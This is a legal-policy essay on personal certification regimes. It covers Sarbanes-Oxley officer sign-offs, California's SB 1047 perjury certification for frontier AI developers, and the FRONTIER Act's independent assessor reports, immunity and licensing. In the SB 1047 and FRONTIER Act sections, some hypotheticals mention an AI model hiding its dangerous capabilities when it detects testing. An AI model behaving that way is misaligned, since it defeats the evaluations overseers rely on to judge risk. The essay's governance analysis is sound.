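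In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts chain CSK Auto, for more than $4 million without accusing him of any part in the accounting fraud there. He settled in 2011 by returning $2.8 million. The leading appeals ruling, SEC v. Jensen, in which Bea wrote about negligence, came in 2016. Peter Jensen had been chief executive of Basin Water, a California company that sold water treatment systems, and the SEC accused him and the finance chief of reporting revenue from sham sales. A judge cleared both men after a trial without a jury. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered a new trial because the SEC had been entitled to a jury. It also held that officers must return the money if the company's misconduct led to the restatement, whether or not they took part.

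Section 304 requires officers to repay bonuses even if they were not at fault, so an officer who never asked about the revenue figures loses the same bonus as one who asked and was deceived. Both therefore have a reason to make sure the figures are right before publication. After publication, the rule can discourage corrections. Only a restatement triggers repayment, so an officer who finds an old error has a financial reason to call it too small to restate. Doing so dishonestly would expose the officer to the knowing offences, but whether an error is material is often arguable.

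The penalty is also mild compared with prison. Officers keep their salaries and lose money they would probably not have earned if the accounts had been right. This makes strict liability easier to defend here than for the egg farmers who went to prison. In 2022 the SEC went further and adopted a rule requiring listed companies themselves to recover excess incentive pay from their executives after a restatement, even if there was no misconduct.

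### Signatures further down the company

Chief executives cannot check every figure themselves, so many companies built chains of lower-level certifications, often called sub-certifications, although the Act does not require them. Before each report, the controller of a division, its senior accountant, signs a statement about the division's figures. Regional managers sign for the divisions below them, and the chief executive and chief financial officer sign last. The lower-level employees do not sign under section 302 or 906, but their employer can fire them for a false statement, and other rules forbid falsifying a company's books or misleading its auditors.

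Whether senior executives learn of a problem depends on who has to sign a form and what it covers. Suppose a sales manager has privately promised a customer that it can return $5 million of goods next quarter, which means the company shouldn't yet count the sale as revenue. A controller who doesn't know about the promise can honestly sign a form confirming that revenue is correct, and so can everyone above, so the promise stays hidden. If the sales manager also has to sign, and the form covers any right of return outside the written contract, the manager must either disclose the promise or lie in writing. Someone then has to pass the answer up, as well as reporting that all the forms came back.

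The same chain can protect the chief executive. With forty clean certificates on file, he can argue that he was neither reckless nor careless, even if he never questioned any of them. But the SEC has not always been satisfied with assurances from subordinates. In an early case that securities lawyers were discussing in April 2004, a 27-year-old executive vice-president was responsible for checking filings before the top officers saw them, and the chief executive had apparently relied on his word. The lawyers took the case as a warning that a colleague's assurance alone would not be enough.

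There is little direct evidence on whether the chains mostly spread knowledge or blame. People who worked with them early on noticed a change in attitude. The aircraft proposal cites a 2006 survey in which 68% of auditors thought the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. One auditor recalled how easy it had been for people to say "I wasn't involved in that". In a similar survey of directors, one said that chief executives now wanted a good audit. These are impressions, and auditors had gained a good deal of work from the Act.

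### Scrushy's acquittal and what followed

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. The case against him, over a $2.7 billion overstatement of earnings, looked overwhelming. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and five former finance chiefs testified against him. At least two of the guilty pleas, in March 2003, included false certification. Scrushy blamed the fraud on his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case* reported. The jury deliberated for 21 days. In June 2005 it acquitted him on every count (CBS News, *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*).

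The certification charge did not make the prosecutors' job easier, because they had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, just as they did for the fraud charges. The Los Angeles Times (2005) explained that jurors who were not convinced he had tried to cheat shareholders would not find that he had knowingly certified false reports either. Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* also blamed the number of charges and a 37-page verdict form for the verdict, which they thought showed little about the certification offence. His local popularity may also have helped him.

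A chain of lower-level certificates would not have given Scrushy's investors much protection either, because the finance chiefs, who would have signed just below him, had taken part in the fraud. Despite Scrushy's earlier acquittal, an Alabama judge hearing a shareholder lawsuit without a jury found in 2009 that he had known of the fraud, and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The shareholders had to show only that he was more likely than not to have known.

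Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since, though there appears to be no official count. At least one later indictment included a false certification charge, over a certificate that the person named on it had allegedly never signed. Francine McKenna overlooked the HealthSouth guilty pleas when she wrote in Boston Review, years after the trial, that Scrushy's was the only prosecution. But her broader complaint, that the Justice Department was reluctant to bring such cases, is hard to dispute.

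One reason is that prosecutors who can prove knowledge can usually bring other charges. The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Financial Officer at Publicly Traded Company Charged* lists 13 counts against Edward DiMaria, the former finance chief of the financial website Bankrate, including false entries in the company's books and false statements to its accountants. None was for false certification. He pleaded guilty in 2018 and was sentenced to ten years in prison, which is also the maximum for a knowing but not wilful violation of section 906.

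The SEC could do more with section 302, since it need not prove a crime. It has occasionally taken a certification case to trial. In one, a civil jury found against Willie Gault, a former American football player who had become chief executive of Heart Tronics, a small company. Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in *Statement on Jury Verdict in Willie Gault/Heart Tronics Case* that the jury had found that Gault made false certifications and knowingly circumvented internal controls.

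The most recent figures suggest that the SEC rarely accuses chief executives or finance chiefs of breaking the certification rule. It brought fewer than two dozen such actions from 2020 to 2024, according to Steinberg and Steinberg's summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. In more than 20 years it had apparently brought just one case based entirely on a knowingly false certification, and none based entirely on a negligent one. The SEC normally adds the certification claim to a fraud case, and most of its targets run small companies. Steinberg and Steinberg call enforcement against executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index "nearly nonexistent".

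They regard this as a deliberate policy choice. Another possible reason is that the SEC does not want to risk losing in court over the negligence standard, and settling avoids a ruling on it. Whatever the reason, an officer at a large company who certifies carelessly has had little to fear from section 302.

### Did the accounts improve?

The Act's effects are hard to measure because it applied to nearly all public companies at about the same time, leaving researchers without a comparable group of exempt companies, and because it came with new regulation of auditors. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard, concluded that the research could not support even provisionally reliable conclusions about the Act's full range of effects. The review also reported that informed observers thought the Act's benefits at least roughly equalled its costs.

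Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a congressional committee that companies had come to design their controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness", so that staff collect documents and complete checklists instead of thinking about what could be wrong. As evidence, he cited how often companies still restate their accounts. This evidence is imperfect, because companies also restate more when they look harder for old errors, but it counts against the claim that certification has made accounts dependable.

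Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested the section 404 reports more directly. They took companies that had restated their accounts because of weak controls and checked whether those companies had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. Only a minority had, and the share fell over time. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report them, as one would expect if officers worried about frightening investors.

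The sample includes only companies whose controls had failed. It leaves out those that found a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, so it does not show that most section 404 reports are wrong. It also doesn't show which officers knew of the weaknesses and hid them, and which had not found them.

### The penalty for having disclosed

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, then asked whether anyone punished companies for not reporting weak controls. They compared two groups of companies that had weak controls and had restated their accounts. One group had reported the weaknesses beforehand, as the law requires, while the other acknowledged them only after announcing the restatement. If enforcement worked as Congress intended, the second group should have fared worse.

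Shareholder lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more likely at companies that had disclosed weaknesses in their controls than at those that had not. SEC sanctions followed the same pattern, though the evidence for them was weaker. "Companies which evidently take SOX 404 to heart are penalized," Weber said in a statement quoted by Compliance Week.

Rice and colleagues suggest that disclosing a weakness in controls makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about it. A shareholder's lawyer who has to prove recklessness can point to last year's report, in which management described the weakness that allowed the error. If the company had reported effective controls, the lawyer would have to find an internal email or a witness instead.

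The extra penalties could have other explanations. Companies may disclose a weakness when it is too serious to hide, and serious weaknesses probably lead to worse restatements, which attract more lawsuits. A study by Matthew Ege and colleagues, publicised by the American Accounting Association (2017), linked reported weaknesses to frauds that came to light later. If companies that disclose weaknesses are more likely to have committed fraud, they would deserve some of their extra penalties. The comparison shows that disclosure did not protect companies after a restatement, but it does not show how much of the difference in penalties disclosure caused.

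An officer who investigates the controls thoroughly may find a material weakness. Section 302 then requires her to tell the auditors and the audit committee, and the section 404 report must disclose the weakness if it remains at year end. If she kept quiet, her certificate would be knowingly false, so she cannot investigate first and decide afterwards whether to report what she finds. Her realistic choice is between a superficial evaluation, after which she can honestly certify what she believes, and a thorough one that may produce evidence against her.

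The thorough evaluation has an advantage that the study could not capture, which is that she may fix the weakness before it causes a restatement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restatement has a 20% chance of ending her career if she disclosed nothing and a 30% chance if she had disclosed the weakness. Suppose also that a superficial evaluation leaves a 9% chance of a restatement. Her overall risk is then:

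0.09 × 0.20 = 1.8%

If she investigates and discloses, her risk is the new chance of a restatement times 30%. That is less than 1.8% only if the investigation cuts the chance of a restatement by more than a third, to below 6%. If she thinks she can repair the controls quickly, she should investigate. If the repairs would take years, or the errors are already in the published accounts, she may be better off not investigating, although investors would want her to.

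A credible penalty for superficial evaluations would change this calculation. Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement but concede, in a release from the American Accounting Association, that it would be difficult because assessing controls involves so much judgement. The SEC can avoid some of that difficulty by bringing more cases like the one against QSGI's officers, because it can prove that an evaluation never happened without disputing anyone's opinion of the controls.

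## California's SB 1047: the dispute over certification under penalty of perjury

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made a senior officer at each frontier AI developer certify every year that the company had complied with its safety requirements, much as chief executives certify accounts. An officer who lied would have committed perjury. The proposal set off the first large public dispute about personal certification of AI safety. Opponents warned that honest developers would go to jail. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury penalty in August, and the governor vetoed the bill in September.

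The bill at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and later only those that also cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered very large modifications of these models. Its aim was to prevent disasters such as attacks with biological weapons, or cyberattacks that did $500 million in damage.

### What the officer would have sworn

SB 1047's certification requirement was strictest in an early version. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify that decision under penalty of perjury. In April Wiener made the certificate optional, and developers of less dangerous models could use it to avoid most of the bill's duties. An Assembly committee removed it in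 June.

The certificate that caused most of the argument was for everyone else. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required an "annual certification under penalty of perjury", signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The officer had to certify that the company had met the bill's requirements, and the document had to include:

- the dangerous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, and how serious they were
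- the results of the company's tests for those capabilities
- an assessment of the risk that the company's safety plan would not prevent harm even if everyone followed it

The last item required the officer to explain how the model might be unsafe, and nobody had to state that it was safe. But the bill also prohibited releasing a model while an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic misuse remained. An officer who certified compliance for a released model was therefore also certifying that no such risk remained, which is close to certifying that a lift is safe.

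The April text held companies to a form of negligence standard, which was stricter than the perjury standard that applied to signatories. A company that had claimed the exemption could lose it by overlooking a danger that another developer or a federal standards body had already identified. An honest mistake was excusable only if the company reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model.

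### Punishment for an honest mistake

In June, the start-up investor Y Combinator and about 140 AI start-ups signed a letter against the bill. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The industry group Chamber of Progress made a similar argument in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It described a hypothetical case in which a criminal uses an AI model to write a phishing email and the developer then faces a perjury investigation. It compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber used a Mustang, and noted that perjury carries up to four years' imprisonment.

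In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that perjury means "knowingly making a false statement under oath". He wrote that neither wrong predictions about a model nor the harms it causes are perjury.

Wiener was right that an honest mistake is not perjury. California's *Penal Code section 118* covers a person who certifies something under penalty of perjury and wilfully states as true a material matter "which he or she knows to be false". Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), a defendant who actually believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Prosecutors also cannot prove that the statement was false with one witness's testimony alone.

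An honest mistake is not perjury, even if it is careless. In the 1890s Carl Von Tiedeman went on trial over a forged deed and testified that a woman had tricked him by posing as the landowner. When shown a photograph and asked whether this was the woman, he answered, "Certainly." Prosecutors then charged him with perjury, alleging that she was not. The judge told the jury that a witness who positively states something false is guilty, because he has claimed knowledge he cannot have. The jury convicted him, but the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1898. In *People v. Von Tiedeman*, Justice Garoutte quoted a treatise saying that a witness who honestly believes his testimony does not commit perjury "though a little diligence would have enabled him to have discovered its falsity".

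So an officer who believed what she signed would not have been guilty of perjury, whether her team had tested the model properly and missed a danger or had tested it badly. Y Combinator's claim was wrong. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had made a narrower claim, that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could put a developer in jail, which was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

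In its August answer to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" but argued that the precise standard was "willfulness", meaning a willingness to act, combined with knowledge of the facts. This distinction mattered little, since an officer who knows the facts and misstates them is lying. The California Supreme Court had already required more than a willing act. In *People v. Hagen*, Werdegar (1998) repeated the test from Von Tiedeman's case, which requires witnesses at least to be aware that they do not know the statement to be true.

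The firm also feared that an officer might face charges for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". But the bill covered only harms that a model might reasonably cause, and an officer who left out a danger because they honestly thought it too remote would not have lied.

A perjury investigation is expensive and frightening even for someone a jury would acquit. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the offence, but also pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

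### Swearing to something uncertain

The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng made a better objection in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He wrote that leading researchers are unsure what harms a model might cause and disagree about which protections are "appropriate", and he asked how a team of developers could then declare under penalty of perjury that it had met the requirements. Even an officer who never made a mistake could have this problem, because she would have to swear to something she did not know.

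Wiener's point that perjury requires a lie does not fully answer this. Section 125 of the California Penal Code treats "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood. Garoutte read the section narrowly, applying it to witnesses who know they have no knowledge of the matter. Such a witness is guilty even if the statement is true. An officer could therefore have committed perjury without believing that anything in the certificate was false, if she swore without qualification that her company complied while aware that she did not know whether it did.

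Suppose the certificate says that tests found no dangerous capabilities, when in fact they found one:

| The officer | Perjury? |
|---|---|
| Knows what the tests found | Yes |
| Has seen no results, is aware that she has no idea what they show, and signs anyway | Probably, under section 125 |
| Reads a reassuring but wrong summary, and believes it | No |
| Believes the summary, and adds that the tests may have missed something | No |

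The officer in the last row has told the reader how sure she is. Such a qualifier does not protect someone who is lying. As the court pointed out in *People v. Dixon* (1950), if the words "in my opinion" were a defense to perjury, nobody careful enough to use them could ever be convicted.

The bill left officers some room to express doubt, because it required an assessment of how the safety plan might fail, but less room in the overall certification of compliance. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have prescribed the format and might have rejected a certificate reading "I think we comply, but experts disagree". An officer would then have had to choose between swearing to more than she knew and leaving her company without a valid certificate. Ng was right to object to this, though a better form could have solved much of the problem.

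Ng himself suggested relying on expert advice as a defence, since it would be evidence that the signer did not intend to lie. He also worried that a jury might decide years later that safeguards a developer had sincerely thought reasonable were not. Such a finding could have lost the company a civil case, but it would not have made the officer guilty of perjury, which depends on what she believed when she signed.

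Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. This seems likely, since an officer loses nothing by adding a paragraph about a remote danger. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which more disclosure, beyond a certain point, was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The required reports of test results would have been harder to pad than the required descriptions of risks.

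### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. This table compares the April text with the final *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which includes changes made in between:

| | April | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Certification of compliance | Statement of compliance |
| Signatory | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The same |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | State attorney general |
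| Law against lying in it | Perjury | Existing law on false documents sent to public agencies |
| What the safety plan must do | Give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm | Set out protections that meet a duty of "reasonable care" |
| Must the officer's checks be described? | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

Reasonable assurance concerns the result, while reasonable care concerns conduct. A lift company gives reasonable assurance by showing good grounds to expect that the brake will hold. It shows reasonable care by proving that it designed and tested the brake as a sensible company would. An officer can learn much more about her colleagues' conduct than about how a new model will behave, so replacing assurance with care met part of Ng's objection. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsoring organisations in *SB 1047 August 15 Author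 Amendments Overview*, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, since courts have centuries of experience with reasonable care. It also pointed out that the earlier text expressly said reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

Brookings thought removing the perjury penalty might not matter much because convictions are rare. That probably understates the change, because even a small chance of prison gives an officer a reason to question her staff. The final bill fined the developer instead, and only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The officer still had to sign, but the bill itself no longer attached any personal penalty to the signature.

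Auditors faced a broader standard. The lead auditor had to sign the annual report, and the bill banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in it. The penalty clause seems to contain a drafting error, because it singles out the paragraph on publishing the report, which was the developer's job. A dishonest auditor would still have been liable, because the same clause penalised auditors who broke any of the other audit rules "intentionally or with reckless disregard". The state could have fined an auditor for recklessly ignoring best practice, even if the auditor believed the whole report was true.

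It is unclear who got the perjury penalty removed. Andreessen Horowitz had asked Wiener to "seriously reconsider" it on 2 August, and Y Combinator had campaigned against it. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* listed its removal in an account of how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had influenced the bill. But Brookings attributes a different change to Anthropic, the limit on lawsuits before harm has occurred or become imminent. When Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, it named early enforcement as a central concern and did not mention perjury. It thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener, quoted in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals but not all. Calvin does not say who asked for "reasonable care".

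The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not cite certification as a reason. The next year he signed a different frontier AI law, SB 53.

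### The officer who did not ask

The two sides argued all summer about whether a perjury penalty would catch too many people, and paid much less attention to whether it would catch too few. Wiener was right that good-faith mistakes are not perjury, but that also protects an officer who believes her certification is true because she never checked it.

The bill required companies to test for dangerous capabilities, so an officer who knew there had been no tests could not honestly have certified compliance. But she could have left the tests to others and asked few questions about them. Suppose a company's testers spend two days checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Their report warns that the results are unreliable because the model may have been hiding what it can do, but the summary says only "no dangerous capabilities found". An officer who reads only the summary and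 believes it can sign that statement without committing perjury. If she reads the full report, she has to disclose the doubt or risk prison, so she is safer not reading it unless she expects it to be reassuring.

Section 125 is of limited help. An officer who knows she is uninformed risks perjury under it, so she has a reason to ask for a briefing, but a short, reassuring one is enough to give her an honest belief. In *People v. Bass*, Fourt (1959) suggested that speaking "rashly and recklessly" about something one does not know to be true might also be perjury. But the court thought the defendant, who had lied about getting narcotics from a doctor, was determined to deceive, so it did not need a rule about recklessness to uphold his conviction.

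The final bill took a better approach by requiring the statement of compliance to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she had reviewed, the testing that supported the statement and any outside parties she had relied on. An officer who had read only the summary would have had to disclose that, and the attorney general could have asked why. If backed by a personal penalty, this requirement would also have met the main objections to perjury, because an officer knows which documents she has read.

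## The FRONTIER Act: the assessor's signature and its immunity

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed signature scheme yet proposed for AI. SB 1047 relied on an officer of the AI company to sign, but this bill relies on outside assessors and does not require anyone at the company to sign anything. An assessing firm could lose its licence for missing a serious danger, even after careful work, but it would be almost impossible to sue.

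The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte took it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

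### What the assessors sign

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer of frontier models as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. The lead auditor signs the audit report, "certifying the results of the audit".

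A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to assess AI developers. The auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, while the IVO judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

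At least every six months, the IVO must send a report to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO's lead partner on the assessment signs it, certifying that:

- the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material
- the IVO was qualified to do the work
- the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as regulations will define them
- the assessment followed the regulations

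None of these statements amounts to a claim that the model is safe. The statements about conflicts and regulations will be the easiest to check once the regulations exist. The statement about accuracy covers the most, and it lacks the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" found on the drug application form. It also covers omissions, so a partner who deliberately leaves out a failed test has signed something false even if every sentence in the report is true. But much of the report will consist of judgements about risk, which are hard to prove inaccurate.

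The report must also describe the materials the IVO reviewed, the methods it used and any limits on its access. A partner who skipped an important test would have to either leave a visible gap in the report or lie about the test.

The same partner later signs something closer to a safety opinion. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the IVO's recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Some of those actions will still be plans, so the partner may have to vouch for a safeguard that nobody has built yet. As in the Omnicare case, a reader might reasonably assume that the signer made some inquiry before giving a formal opinion, but seven days leaves little time for one.

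The bill handles later discoveries better than the drug form did in the Zolgensma case. If an IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. But the seven days begin only when the IVO makes that determination, so an IVO with a vague worry can put off the deadline by not investigating.

An assessor also depends on what the client reveals, like the attorney who cleared the fryer without knowing it was a copy. The bill requires very large developers to give the IVO access to their records, systems and staff, but only "upon request". Developers that refuse can be fined up to $1 million a day. Under a similar rule, an assessor who asked Boeing only for the final safety assessments of the MAX might never have learned of the ten-second simulator result.

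### Different standards for different documents

The bill treats false statements differently depending on who makes them and where.

| Document | State of mind required | Penalty in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's transparency report on a new model | Knowing, with a good-faith exception | Up to $1 million a day |
| Developer's registration statement | None stated | $10,000 a day |
| Developer's post-assessment report | None stated | Up to $1 million a day |
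| Lead auditor's report | No rule against false statements | None |
| IVO's report or opinion | Knowing | Loss of licence |

A developer publishes a transparency report with each new model, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk. It may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in the report or convey a false impression. The bill makes an exception for statements that were both in good faith and reasonable. This exception would probably be most useful to a developer that keeps its account of a dangerous capability vague to avoid instructing attackers. It seems redundant for a company that honestly believes its statement, since that company has not knowingly said anything false. Such a company would need the exception if a court decided that "knowingly" required only that it meant to publish the statement. A careless inaccuracy would then not qualify, because it was unreasonable,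 and the standard would be close to negligence. That reading is unlikely, because courts normally apply "knowingly" to the falsehood as well.

In the post-assessment report, the developer summarises the IVO's findings for the Under Secretary. The bill penalises any "material misrepresentation or omission" in this report and does not mention knowledge. Since the same section uses "knowingly" for IVOs, a court would probably conclude that the drafters left the word out on purpose, and that an honest mistake is enough for a fine.

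The bill is therefore strictest about the company's summary of the IVO's report, which is fairly easy to get right because the company can check it against the report. It is more forgiving about the transparency report, in which the company describes its own tests. Strict liability is fairer when people can easily avoid mistakes, but a company has more to gain from ignorance when it writes the transparency report, because if it never runs a test, it has no result that it must publish.

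The bill would bar an IVO from "knowingly" misrepresenting anything material in its reports or signed opinions. Unlike the False Claims Act, the bill does not define "knowingly", so recklessness probably would not count, though a court might treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that lies, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence for failing to meet its obligations.

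The lead auditor faces even less risk of punishment under the FRONTIER Act. The ban on misrepresentation applies only to IVOs, the fines apply only to developers, and the auditor does not need a licence. The main legal risk to a dishonest auditor would therefore come from other laws. SB 1047's final text, by contrast, would have penalised an auditor who recklessly broke the audit rules.

### Immunity and "willful misconduct"

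The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from all claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct". Suppose an IVO reports that a model's safeguards are adequate, and the model then carries out a cyberattack that does $3 billion in damage without hurting anyone. The owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO, even if its lead partner had lied.

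The bill borrows its definition of that phrase from 42 U.S.C. 247d-6d, part of a 2005 law that protects the makers and distributors of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To commit wilful misconduct, a defendant must have acted, or failed to act:

1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
2. knowingly, without legal or factual justification; and
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

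A plaintiff has to prove all three elements, and the 2005 law requires courts to treat this standard as harder to meet than any form of negligence or recklessness. An IVO partner who suspects that a model can help make a biological weapon, and signs without testing it, has been reckless at worst, so the firm would be immune. A partner who arranges not to see the test results might satisfy the second element if the court accepts wilful blindness as knowledge. The plaintiff would still have to show a wrongful purpose, though keeping a client happy might count as one.

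The third element suits vaccines better than AI catastrophes. A vaccine maker can often estimate how many people a product will help and how many it will harm, whereas the danger from a frontier model may be a small chance of an enormous loss. If a model had a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster, few people would call its safeguards adequate, yet the model would not be "highly likely" to do more harm than good. A court could avoid this result by multiplying the size of the possible harm by its probability, though the wording does not clearly support that.

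The plaintiff must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the usual civil test of "more likely than not" but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. She also cannot demand the IVO's internal documents until the court has rejected any motion to dismiss, and the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the published version of the IVO's report. She would therefore have to describe what the partner knew without having seen the emails that might show it. She also loses automatically if the IVO complied with its duties under the section and with all applicable regulations and official guidance.

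The bill grants this immunity to "an IVO", which it defines as an organisation, and does not mention the partner who signs. The vaccine law, by contrast, expressly protects the employees of the bodies it covers. Read literally, the bill might let an injured person sue the partner, but not her firm, for ordinary negligence under state law. A court might well extend the immunity to her, since the firm would probably have to pay any damages awarded against her. If the drafters meant to leave her exposed, it is odd that they did not say so.

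There is a reasonable case for some protection, because a single catastrophe could bring claims far larger than an assessment firm could pay or insure, and competent firms might refuse the work. But a cap on damages would solve much of that problem while still holding careless firms liable. Unlike the vaccine law, the FRONTIER Act does not set up a fund to compensate people who are injured and cannot sue.

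### A licence that depends on being right

The bill's licensing rules are much harder on IVOs. Section 3(c) requires the Under Secretary to issue regulations under which an IVO loses its licence, regardless of its state of mind, if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" adequate protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry out that fix.

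Nobody has to be hurt first. Like Missouri's engineering board, the Under Secretary could act on inadequate safeguards before they led to a disaster.

A lead partner may have to decide whether to run an extra test for whether a model hides its abilities when it detects that it is being tested. Like SB 1047's perjury penalty, the ban on knowing misrepresentation makes it safer for her to skip the test, as long as the report does not claim that she ran it. The immunity does not change this, because it protects her firm from lawsuits for carelessness. But the licensing rule gives her a reason to run the test, because if the flaw exists, the firm can protect its licence only by finding it and recommending a good fix.

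The strength of that reward depends on whether anyone else would find the flaw. The bill gives the Under Secretary two useful ways to learn of one. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe they have happened, and the Under Secretary can order new assessments to check an IVO's findings. If she seldom orders them, an IVO will usually keep its licence whether it looked hard or barely looked.

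The licensing rule may also punish an IVO for finding its own mistakes. Suppose it approves a model's safeguards in January and discovers in April that they never worked. It must file a supplemental report within a week. Under the bill, an IVO can keep its licence if it identified the problem in such a report, but it must also show that the failure was the developer's fault and not the result of a deficient assessment. The developer could not have ignored a recommendation between January and April, because nobody had made one. On a literal reading, the IVO's honest report is therefore evidence for revoking its licence. Officers who must repay bonuses when they restate accounts are similarly tempted to leave old errors uncorrected.

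Regulations could remove much of this problem. The bill does not define "verified", and the Under Secretary might decide that an IVO which promptly corrects a careful assessment has not committed a deficiency. Without a rule like this, an IVO has a strong reason to look for problems before it signs, but less reason to continue afterwards.

The exception also gives IVOs a reason to recommend many fixes, since a fix they recommended may save the licence later. Clients' displeasure would restrain this a little, but the Under Secretary would have trouble picking out the important recommendations from a list of two hundred.

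### What happens to the person who signs

The licence belongs to the firm. If the firm loses it, the lead partner may lose her job, but the bill does not stop her from signing for another IVO. By contrast, an engineer whose licence is revoked cannot seal plans in that state for any employer. The bill also sets no fine or prison term for signing a false report.

Prosecutors could still charge the signing partner under section 1001 with lying to the government, because the IVO sends its report directly to a federal official. The immunity covers "claims for loss", which should not include a criminal prosecution. But section 1001 requires a knowing lie, so it would not apply to a partner who merely asked too few questions.

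The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, or stop using it, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or got someone else to violate it, would face up to ten years in prison, the only prison term in the bill itself. The civil fine would be up to $10 million a day and could apply to individuals who knew of the order and helped the company break it.

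An executive could therefore go to prison for running a model after the government had forbidden it, but nothing in the bill would punish the same executive personally for giving the IVO misleading test results. Tying criminal liability to an order makes prosecutions easier, because receipt of the order leaves little doubt about what the company knew. But the government issues the order only after someone has noticed the danger. An IVO that determines there is an imminent risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but it can make that determination only if the same partner has looked for the risk.

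### Developers choosing their own assessors

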